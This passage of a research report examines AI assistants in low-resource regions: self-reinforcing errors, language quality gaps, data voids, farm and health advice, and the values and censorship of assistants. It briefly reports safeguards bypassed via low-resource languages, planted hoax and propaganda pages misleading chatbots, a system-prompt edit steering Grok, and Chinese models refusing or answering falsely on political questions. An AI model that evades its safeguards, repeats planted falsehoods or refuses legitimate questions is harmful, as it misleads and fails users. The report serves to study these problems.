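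Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm that finds better information can profit from it. That argument fails where rivals cannot reach the users, as with Zimbabwe's WhatsApp bundles.

Relying on one assistant can make errors easier to detect, because a health ministry has only one system to test and one company to call, but this helps only if someone does the testing. A 2021 model suggests why mistakes may otherwise go unnoticed. Each person does best by choosing the most accurate assistant, but when everyone does so, no neighbour has a different answer that could reveal an error.

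The argument about discovery applies only loosely to a dominant assistant. If the only assistant recommends one maize variety to every farmer in a valley, nobody may learn that another grows better there. But an assistant seldom receives harvest results, so it doesn't build up a record as the people in the model do. Farmers also watch each other's fields, and many would plant what they planted last year whatever the assistant recommended.

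### When errors come back as sources

An assistant's wrong answers can outlast the conversation. A teacher might ask how to mix a sugar and salt solution, receive the wrong amounts and post them on a school website. The assistant may later find that page when it searches the web for a parent, or its developer may collect the page as training text for the next model. A careful user who followed the assistant's link to the page would seem to find the amounts confirmed, although the page only repeats the assistant's earlier answer.

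The opportunity for this is growing. Druck and Smith, of the search-marketing firm Graphite, estimate that people now publish as many AI-generated articles online as human-written ones.

Research on the training route began with a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that when models are trained repeatedly on their own output, that output loses variety and eventually stops resembling the original text. Druck and Smith explain the effect with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, there is about a 73% chance that at least one number never comes up. If they then make a new die whose odds match those ten rolls, it can never land on a missing number.

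*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether several models degrade less than one when they are trained on their own output. The researchers divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, the models wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided up again for further training. The single model was the best at predicting real text at first, because it had the most training data, but it got worse quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average. The group of 16 started worst and improved. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with real text in each round reduced the decline but changed the pattern little.

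Those models had 125 million to 350 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant, and predicting Wikipedia text is only a rough measure of factual accuracy. Commercial developers also filter their training text and keep adding new human writing. The experiment supports the idea that variety slows the decay, but it can't be used to estimate how fast a real assistant would decline.

Druck and Smith tested the search route by having models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer questions from real web pages, turn their answers into online articles, and answer again with those articles among their sources. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, and 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. The models cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality. In an example about Twitch, one streamer who had appeared in half of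 the answers appeared in all of them after five rounds, while another who had often appeared dropped out of the answers.

This process does not favour true details over false ones. Different names survived in nine repeats of the Twitch simulation. A wrong detail that appears in some of an assistant's answers might therefore disappear or become permanent. This is an inference, because the simulations excluded factual questions. They also left out new human writing, and most designs forced the model to read its own articles.

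In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the South Korean search company NAVER tested how AI-written pages affect the accuracy of factual answers. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and ten web pages for each, then gradually added 20 AI-written articles per question. By the end, 67% of the available pages and about 80% of the top ten search results were AI-written, yet the share of correct answers stayed at around 68% to 70%. The AI-written articles summarised the original pages and were right more often than those pages, so the answers came from less varied sources without becoming less accurate.

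When a traditional keyword search put deliberately false articles in about a fifth of the top results, the model almost never cited them, and its accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%. A search that used a language model to rank the pages kept nearly all of the false articles out. This is fairly good evidence against a rapid spiral, at least in English, where most questions have many pages that can outweigh a bad one. A question in Shona may bring up only two or three pages, and one of them might be an assistant's earlier answer.

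The closest case outside the laboratory is "bixonimania", a condition that a research team invented and put information about online. It supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. Several popular chatbots then described it as real (Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*), although there were obvious clues that it was fake (Smithsonian magazine, *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*). Three researchers in India later cited the invented papers about it as genuine in the medical journal Cureus, which retracted their article after the hoax came to light (*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*).

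The case shows that the same planted pages can mislead several companies' assistants at once, so a user who asked two of them might have heard about the same imaginary disease from both. It does not show an assistant's own mistake coming back, because people wrote the false papers on purpose. It is also unclear whether the Indian researchers found those papers through a chatbot.

A region with one dominant assistant is probably more exposed to this loop, since that assistant could write much of the new text in the region's languages, and models seem to prefer their own writing. Several assistants would also draw on one another's text, which would slow the convergence but might not prevent it. In a simulation that Druck and Smith cite, models that shared a collection of documents also grew more alike. Hodel and West recommend subsidising models that learn from less common text and serve minority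 communities. But in their experiment, the models that each had less text started out worse, so a region that funded its own assistant for these reasons might get weaker answers for some time before it saw any benefit.

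## How much worse answers are in low-resource languages

An assistant's error rate in English is a poor guide to its error rate in Shona. For the best models of 2026, the gap with English is now small in several languages that assistants handled badly two years ago. It is still large for the smaller models that many regional assistants use, and for facts recorded only locally or not at all.

### Why quality falls

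Developers have little text in low-resource languages to train on. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) report in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages used for training, has more than 4 billion documents in languages other than English. About 13% of these are in Russian and 7% in French, while all African languages together account for less than 0.5%. Languages with many speakers can also lack text. *IndicParam* (2025), a set of test questions in Indian languages, classes Maithili and Rajasthani as extremely low-resource, although each has more than ten million speakers.

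A model trained on little text in one language may fall back on a related one. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found this in maths problems in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines. The word "lawas" means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in Cebuano, which has more speakers. In several failed answers, the model started reasoning about health instead of time. Such errors were rare, but misreading "week" in instructions for taking a medicine could be dangerous.

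Low-resource languages also cost more to process, because software splits their words into more tokens. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured this for 20 African languages. With GPT-5's splitting method, an English word takes 1.22 tokens on average, a Shona word 2.62 and an Amharic word 8.97. Providers charge developers by the token, and models write one token at a time, so answers become more expensive and slower. Somide estimates that a health service answering 200,000 questions a month would pay about US$51,000 a year in English and US$377,000 in Amharic. The model could also take into account only about 14,000 Amharic words during a long conversation, compared with 105,000 English ones.

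These figures probably overstate the penalty, because Somide compares tokens per word, and one word in Shona or Amharic often expresses what takes several words in English. The Shona word "ndinokuda", for example, means "I love you". In a Rwandan study described below, answers in Kinyarwanda used about 30% more tokens than answers in English, whereas Somide's per-word figure is 88%. The penalty also depends on the developer. Amharic words take 7.4 times as many tokens as English ones with GPT-5's tokenizer, but only 2.5 times as many with the tokenizer in Google's Gemma 4.

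Tuning is harder too, because it relies on people who can judge answers in the language. Developers often use a second model as the judge, but that model may be no better at the language than the one being tuned. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 650 research papers that mention this method and found only 33 that focused on multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of the 33 relied too heavily on the automated judge, and most used only one judge model.

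Most safety research has also been in English. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests in English, but with 79% of them in at least one of several low-resource languages. Developers have improved their safeguards since then. *TukaBench* (2026) now tests them in seven African languages, but it leaves out languages for which reliable translators are hard to find, so it may understate the problem in smaller ones. The same weakness could affect people with no harmful intent, for example if the assistant leaves out a warning it would have given in English, but this is an inference, since these tests measure refusals.

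An assistant that searches the web in a low-resource language finds fewer pages to correct its mistakes. One remedy is to search in English. A Bengali farm-advice system described in *Cost-Efficient Cross-Lingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) translates each question into English, replaces colloquial terms with scientific ones and looks for the answer in English manuals. This works only if the translation is right and the manuals cover local crops.

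Voice adds more steps. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes farm-advice services that turn speech into text, translate it, and turn the reply back into speech. If speech recognition, translation, the answer and the translation back were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, only 81% of replies would be right at all four steps. Each step usually works worst in the languages whose speakers most need voice.

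### What tests of 2026 models found

Han and colleagues had professional translators put the same questions into 12 Southeast Asian languages, so differences in score reflect the language, not the question. They classified eight as low-resource: Malay, Cebuano, Javanese, Sundanese, Burmese, Ilocano, Khmer and Lao. The table gives the English scores, followed by the average for those eight. Maths and science scores are percentages of correct answers, and the reading score measures how closely an answer matches the correct words from a passage.

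| Model | Maths | Science | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 / 96.4 | 86.5 / 86.1 | 87.9 / 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 / 95.4 | 84.9 / 82.6 | 87.1 / 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 / 92.8 | 85.3 / 83.3 | 73.8 / 65.8 |
| SEA-LION v4 (27 billion parameters) | 96.0 / 83.8 | 78.1 / 71.5 | 85.6 / 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 92.8 / 77.2 | 71.0 / 63.6 | 84.7 / 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 87.6 / 38.8 | 52.0 / 24.5 | 71.1 / 37.2 |

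The leading commercial models lose three or four points in maths and less in science, while the smallest model in the table loses more than half its maths score. A school that runs a small open model on its own computers to save money could therefore serve Khmer speakers much worse than English speakers, even if the model seemed adequate when staff tested it in English. Most of the team works at Google, whose model came first, but Claude's results show nearly the same pattern.

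Translated questions cannot show whether a model knows things that matter locally. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) instead collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, including 32 African and 14 Indian ones, from school, university, professional and licensing exams and other existing sources. They then had GPT-5.5 translate each question into English and tested the models on both versions.

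The three largest commercial models did better in the original language than in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 79.7% versus 71.2%, GPT-5.5 77.5% versus 71.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 74.5% versus 70.2%. A model may recall a local fact more easily in the language in which people wrote about it. But nobody checked all the translations, and a bad one would lower the English score. Most of the open models did better in English, some by more than ten points.

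The three models had more trouble with local knowledge, scoring between 83% and 86% on well-documented facts about a place, such as major wars, but between 67% and 75% on facts found mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments or regional cooking. Romanou and colleagues also found that 23 models as a group did no better than guessing, in either language, on 13.6% of questions about particular places. The share was 30% for Nigeria and 34% for Ghana. On about half of these Ghanaian questions, the models did significantly worse than guessing, which suggests that many of them chose the same wrong answer, unless the answer key was wrong. Asking a second assistant, or asking in English, would rarely help with questions on which the models as a group did no better than guessing.

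Romanou and colleagues warn that the test's scores can't be used to rank languages, because each language has different exams. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94% in Turkish, 45% in Ewe (a language of Ghana and Togo) and 23% in Oromo, one of Ethiopia's largest languages. Guessing would give 25%. But the model scored only 32% in Galician, which is close to Portuguese and which large models handle well, so some of the question sets are probably unusually difficult or contain mistakes.

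A different test supports that explanation for Oromo. *AfrIFact* (2026) measured how well models judge claims about culture and news. When GPT-5.2 was given evidence with each claim, it was right about 98% of the time in English and 82% on average in ten African languages. It scored about 81% in Oromo and 84% in Shona. Its lowest score was about 72%, in Swahili, which has more web text than most of the others, so the amount of text does not fully explain the scores.

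### Whether the gap is closing

The gap between English and African languages seems to be narrowing in newer models. Azime and colleagues report results on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 37 points lower in the African languages than in English, while Gemma 3, at the same size, scored 27 points lower. In 2025 GPT-4.1 averaged 81% in English and 67% in the African languages.

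The next generation of models narrowed the gap again. On INCLUDE-2.0 questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as physics questions, Gemma 3 scored four points lower in the original languages than in English, while the slightly larger Gemma 4 scored only about one point lower. GoTo built its Indonesian model on Gemma 3, so moving to the newer version might help its users more than adding training text. A larger model of the same generation is not a reliable substitute, because Romanou and colleagues found that size raised scores in both English and other languages but found no reliable evidence that it narrowed the gap.

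Developers support the languages with the most speakers first, according to *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025), which describes models that a Ugandan organisation built to cover the country's other languages. A Swahili speaker may therefore soon get answers nearly as good as those in English, while a neighbour who speaks a smaller language waits much longer.

Neither DeepSEA nor INCLUDE-2.0 tested Meta's current assistant. Their only Meta models are versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, so the size of the gap for a Shona speaker who can use only Meta AI is unknown. In INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best model overall. Another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. This suggests that people with access to only the best assistant would lose little in most languages. The greater danger is that the only available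 assistant is not among the best, or that its provider uses a small model to limit the cost of free service.

### One health question in two languages

We can follow a question through both languages in a Rwandan study. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues recruited 101 community health workers, who treat common illnesses in villages after limited training. The workers submitted 7,143 spoken questions in Kinyarwanda. Malaria was the most common named topic, so a typical question might be about a feverish child. The worker would give the child's age, sex and symptoms, describe what they had done so far, and ask a doctor what to do next.

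Software transcribed the recording and a linguist corrected the text. For the first half of the questions, a Rwandan tool built for the language translated them into English, and linguists left only about a fifth of its translations unchanged. The researchers then switched to GPT-4o, a general foreign model, and the linguists left about 96% of its translations unchanged.

The models then answered the question twice, once from the Kinyarwanda text and once from the English. Their instructions were in English both times, according to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a later study of the same data. The average answer was 905 tokens long and cost US$0.0035 in English, compared with 1,173 tokens and US$0.0044 in Kinyarwanda. Senior doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and fit with local conditions. The Kinyarwanda answers scored 0.15 lower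 on average.

All four models that could write Kinyarwanda still scored higher than the Rwandan doctors and nurses who answered the same questions. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. In English, the best model, Gemini 2, beat the doctors by 0.83 points on average.

The 0.15 is less certain than it looks, because the raters scored 401 questions in English and 105 different ones in Kinyarwanda. An average is also a poor measure of rare but dangerous answers. The raters seemed to prefer the models' long, structured replies to the clinicians' short ones. Nurses had also removed more than a fifth of the questions beforehand, many presumably because they lacked details a clinician would need.

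People outside a study often leave needed details out of their questions. *KrishokTech* (2026), which describes a Bengali farm-advice system, gives the example of a farmer who asks, "Which pesticide should I spray?" without naming the crop. An English speaker could leave out the same detail, but Bengali farmers may also type in Latin letters and use everyday words that don't appear in farming manuals. The search may then find guidance for a different crop, and the model may turn it into a fluent recommendation with a dose that no source supports. The Bengali system therefore checks each request before answering, and may ask for the missing detail or refer the farmer to a human adviser.

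Other answers are correct but too vague to use. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) points out that a model may tell a farmer to apply fertiliser appropriately, when the farmer needs to know how many kilograms of urea to spread per hectare and on which days after transplanting. An accuracy score that counts only false statements would miss this failure.

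### News answers in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest test of how assistants handle news in different languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages about the news. They used a shared core of 30 questions, and journalists reviewed every answer for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether it separated fact from opinion, according to Radiodays Europe.

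The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, for example when an assistant attributed a false statement to a news outlet that never made it. Major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of sourcing.

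The EBU (2025) concluded that the problem was not tied to any language, market or assistant. This is useful evidence that English speakers also get poor answers about the news, but it provides little evidence about low-resource languages in poorer regions, because all the broadcasters were from Europe, North America or Georgia and none worked in an African or South Asian language.

The assistants were improving at the time. In a BBC study published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant problems, and the comparable figure in the later EBU study was 37%, according to ASIS International. The EBU wanted to repeat the research regularly and asked developers to publish their own results by language and market. No follow-up study seems to have appeared in 2026, so these figures describe assistants that their developers have since replaced.

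### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which a search finds few or no reliable pages, so whoever publishes something about it can supply the answer. Voids occur in every language, but they are easier to create in a language with little text online. If a topic has 3,000 accurate pages in English, 12 false ones would make up 0.4% of the total. If it has three accurate pages in Shona, 12 false ones would make up 80%.

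The best-known test used false claims from the Pravda network, about 150 websites that spread the Russian government's claims and publish tens of thousands of articles a week. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put these false claims to ten leading chatbots, which repeated them as fact a third of the time, according to Lawfare. One claim was about a Danish F-16 pilot who did not exist. Reputable outlets had no reason to write about him, so propaganda could easily dominate a search for him. In another case, Mistral's chatbot cited a Pravda article for the false story that a Ukrainian interpreter had fled to Bulgaria.

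Critics objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions and that many of them were obscure. If many were obscure, a third overestimates how often ordinary users get propaganda. But few reliable pages answer obscure questions, so the objection is also consistent with a data void.

In January 2026 the research group Policy Genome reported on a test that put seven questions about Russian propaganda to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Alice, a Russian assistant. The language of the question affected how likely the answers were to contain propaganda, according to Euronews (2026). Seven questions are too few for a reliable rate. The war in Ukraine has also received enormous coverage in Russian, so these differences may come from what is written in Russian or from how a company tuned its assistant, rather than from a shortage of pages.

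Nobody seems to have run a similar test in a language like Shona, so the danger there is inferred. The means to exploit it already exist, since the Pravda network publishes machine-written pages in dozens of languages, according to Prishtina Insight, and each new language costs it very little. These pages can also reach models through training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found them in Common Crawl, a public web archive that FineWeb2 and many other training datasets draw from.

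An assistant can avoid some voids by searching in English and translating the results. That would work for a false story about a vaccine used worldwide, because English pages would contradict it. It would not work for a rumour about a local by-election or a contaminated well, which probably only local people have written about. A health ministry or newspaper could do much to fill such a void by publishing a few clear pages in the local language, since few other pages would compete with them.

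### When a weak answer is better than none

Supporters of AI advice reply that English is the wrong comparison. A mother who speaks only Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, cannot use a better English answer, so for her the alternative to an imperfect Assamese answer is no answer. *MATRI* (2026) describes a WhatsApp service for pregnant women in English, Hindi and Assamese that used to send scripted messages. The service collected the questions women typed but could not answer those outside the script. Researchers used 781 of these questions to test an assistant that answers routine questions and tells women when a symptom needs urgent care.

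The Rwandan results also support this view. A health worker with a question may have no doctor to ask, and raters scored the models' answers above the doctors' even in Kinyarwanda. Each model reply cost less than half a US cent, compared with US$5.43 for a doctor's, though the researchers think they paid doctors more than the usual rate. Checking the answers would cost far more than producing them, since Rutunda and colleagues paid raters US$9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that price, checking one question every working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than US$13 million a year.

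Whether a less accurate assistant is still useful depends on how much its mistakes cost. Suppose good advice about a pest earns a farmer US$10 and bad advice loses US$30. An assistant that is right 80% of the time gains the farmer an average of US$2 per question, but one that is right 70% of the time loses US$2. The break-even point is 75%. If a mistake cost only US$10, the break-even point would be 50%. A ten-point drop in accuracy from one language to another could therefore make advice on pesticide doses harmful, while advice on when to plant beans, where mistakes cost less, remained useful.

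Farm-advice services provide the most field evidence. Virtual Agronomist has given advice through WhatsApp for more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits it with yields up to 1.6 times as high and profits up to 4.7 times as high. These are best cases, and farmers who follow such a service closely may have done better than their neighbours even without it.

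Users seem to like these services. Collis and colleagues surveyed 800 farmers who had tried services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar and reported a net promoter score of about 60, which is high. The score is the percentage who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* describes a survey of 450 Kenyans who used FarmerChat, an assistant from the non-profit Digital Green, which was a partner in the survey. Most were new to digital advice and trusted what FarmerChat told them, but that trust is useful only if the advice is good.

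Early observations of FarmerChat in India and Kenya suggest that farmers with less schooling particularly need to use it by voice, according to Rural 21. They also trusted it more when its advice matched their own experience. That could protect them from some mistakes but would also make them less likely to accept correct advice that surprised them.

Satisfaction and trust do not show whether harvests improved. AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa* reports mixed results from earlier programmes that sent farming advice to phones. Some changed what farmers did, and others had no detectable effect. These results may not apply to an assistant, because the programmes mostly sent fixed messages, whereas an assistant can answer a farmer's specific question.

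Two randomised trials of FarmerChat should give better evidence. One, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, covers 600 villages in Kenya, runs until March 2027 and will measure farmers' knowledge, productivity and income. The other, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages in the Oromia region and runs until the end of 2027. Most people there speak Oromo, in which leading models scored 23% on one of the 2026 tests and about 81% on another.

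## Whose values the assistant carries and whether users adopt them

Some questions have no answer that a test could score as correct. A 17-year-old might ask an assistant whether to leave school and marry, or a farmer might ask whether to lend money to a brother who has not repaid the last loan. Any useful reply has to weigh values like independence and family duty, which people in different countries weigh differently. If most people in a region take such questions to one assistant, they get advice with the same leanings. How much that matters depends on whether they adopt those leanings, which researchers know much less about than the leanings themselves.

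### How values get into an assistant

An assistant first acquires values from its training text. A model learns which opinions tend to follow which words, so it picks up the attitudes of people who write a lot online. Little of that text is in African languages, so a model that gives marriage advice in Shona has presumably learned most of what it associates with marriage from text in other languages.

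The people who rate replies add their own preferences. If raters prefer answers that recommend a counsellor to answers that recommend an uncle, tuning will make the model recommend counsellors to everyone, including people who have no counsellor nearby.

Some developers also publish the values they want their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic uses its constitution to train its Claude models. Under that constitution, Claude should be even-handed on contested political subjects and, by default, not volunteer its own opinions. But someone still has to decide which subjects are contested. Some countries have settled, in opposite ways, whether the state should punish homosexuality, while others still debate it. An assistant that presents two equal sides everywhere will seem biased in many countries.

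Developers also choose what to leave out of the training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. They argue that Russian-language pages on subjects such as gay rights mostly repeat the state's position because the law suppresses other views. That is a good reason to distrust the raw text, but the filtering also meant that people outside Russia decided which Russian views the model would learn from.

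The provider's system prompt and the laws it must obey can override all of this.

### Grok in May 2025

One edit to a system prompt can change what an assistant says across unrelated conversations. After such an edit in May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the discredited claim that there is a campaign to kill white South Africans. It did so even in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, according to Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

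After blaming an unauthorised edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

People noticed within hours because Grok's claims were out of place and its replies on X are public. An instruction that affected only relevant questions in private chats would have been much harder to spot. A farmer who asked about land reform and received a slanted answer would have no reason to suspect the system prompt.

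### Comparing assistants with the World Values Survey

The most common way to measure an assistant's values is to give it an opinion survey. The World Values Survey has interviewed people in many countries about religion, family and politics, most recently between 2017 and 2022. Researchers ask a model the same questions and compare its answers with those of people in each country.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a typical design. The researchers put 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 combinations of country and language, using four versions of the prompt, and collected 21,008 answers. Kenya was the only sub-Saharan country, and its questions were in English, so even a careful design can miss the people who depend most on one assistant.

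The best-known result comes from Tao and colleagues, who tested five GPT models in 2024. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' values closely resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt specified. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that, in the same study, naming a country brought the answers closer to its people's views in some cases and had no effect or made the match worse in others.

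Researchers also test how accurately models describe what people in a given country think. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models placed all countries close together, near the middle of almost every scale, although survey results differ widely. Newer models seem to be more accurate. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with survey data from 40 countries. The models placed countries accurately but were unreliable about how each country's values had changed. They might therefore describe a country's recent views correctly but mislead a user about whether those views were shifting.

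An assistant can describe a country's values accurately without applying them in its advice. It might correctly report that most Zimbabweans consider religion important, then leave religion out when a Zimbabwean asks for advice about a marriage. Matching the majority can also be a problem. If 70% of a country agrees with a statement and the assistant always agrees with it, the other 30% never hear their own view from the assistant.

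### The objection that survey answers are unstable

Khan and colleagues argue that much of this measurement reflects how researchers ask the questions. They put 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large, changing only the presentation. They listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" in some versions and reversed the order in others. They also asked for the number of the chosen option in some versions and its full text in others.

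These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than people's answers vary between countries. With answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the survey was 0.114, and many of the formatting effects were larger. The same model, asked the same question, might therefore look closer to Germany in one layout and closer to Nigeria in another.

They also found that a model's resemblance to a culture on a few issues did not predict its resemblance on others. They revisited a study that had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria, and its main findings did not hold up once the models could answer that they were indifferent.

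This is a strong objection to ranking assistants by the country they resemble, at least for models of that generation. If an assistant's values shift with the wording of a question, two neighbours may also get advice with different leanings, which weakens the idea that a dominant assistant pulls everyone in one direction.

The objection is weaker against studies of ordinary written answers. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements differed between models from different parts of the world, and one model's judgement of the same person could differ between two languages. American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Relatives in different countries who ask the same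 assistant about a politician, one in Arabic and the other in English, may therefore get different impressions.

### Subjects censored in China

Assistants from different developers differ most clearly on subjects that the Chinese government censors. These differences matter outside China because DeepSeek has a noticeable share of assistant use in several African countries, and some regional assistants are built on Chinese models.

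China requires companies to restrict political content before they release an assistant. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, a provider must submit 2,000 test questions. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model can pass and still refuse many legitimate questions about politics.

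In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

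Pan and Xu considered whether the training text could explain this, since Chinese websites are themselves censored. As that explanation predicts, all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger, and it shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the rules took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu do not claim that this proves the rules were the cause, and they note that ChatGLM's academic origins may also have mattered.

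Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, sent models identical political requests and changed only whether the events took place in China, in a foreign country or in an invented one. The Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that officials worry more about people acting together than about criticism.

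CEIAS found that Chinese models do not always give ordinary answers about another country's politics, such as Kenya's. In April 2026 its researcher asked four of these models the same 40 questions, on topics from cuisine to human rights, about each of 36 countries, and tested Taiwan separately. When asked how Australia saw the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. These diversions depended on the topic of the question, not on the country's relations with China. The table shows the share of answers on the ten most sensitive topics in which Chinese positions replaced much or all of the answer.

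| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Questions about food, geography and education got normal answers, except those about Taiwan. The test is limited because Claude, another company's model, scored the answers and the researcher asked each question only once per language. The questions also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, and those hosts may add their own instructions.

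These patterns persist in some newer models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests built on benign claims and 18% of those built on claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models tested, compliance was less than ten points lower on the China-critical claims than on the benign ones. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical claims (83%) than with the benign ones (70%).

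The US government has reached similar conclusions, though it has an interest in the success of American companies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that government testers found DeepSeek gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. The same testers, from CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, later found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Someone who asks in Swahili might therefore encounter less of this slant than someone who asks in Mandarin, but these tests covered no African language.

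It is unclear how much of the censorship would remain if a model ran on another country's computers. Restrictions in the model's parameters are present in every copy, while restrictions in a company's online service affect only that service. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 sensitive questions about China differed from those of other models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon did not. CEIAS cites another study that found censorship in copies of R1 running locally, and Liu and colleagues found the China gap even among models that anyone can download.

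### State media in the training text

A government can influence an assistant without regulating it, by publishing a large share of the text that models learn a language from. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb collections of training text for pages from state media. They defined state media broadly, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and separately recorded which outlets a government controls. Multiplying state media's share of the text in a language by the controlled outlets' share of that state media text gives the controlled outlets' share of all text in the language.

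| Language | Text from any state media | Part of that from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% | 2.8% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The government that controls a state outlet is sometimes a foreign one. The team's 2025 labels count the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled, including Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur. Some of the Uyghur total may therefore reflect the US government's views rather than the Chinese government's. In Hausa, almost all the state media text comes from independent outlets, presumably foreign services such as BBC Hausa, so editors in Europe may have considerable influence on how an assistant presents the news to Hausa speakers.

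State media accounts for well under 1% of the English text, but government-controlled outlets' share of the state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. Publishers have good reasons to protect their work, but blocking these programs means government-controlled outlets make up more of the pages that are collected.

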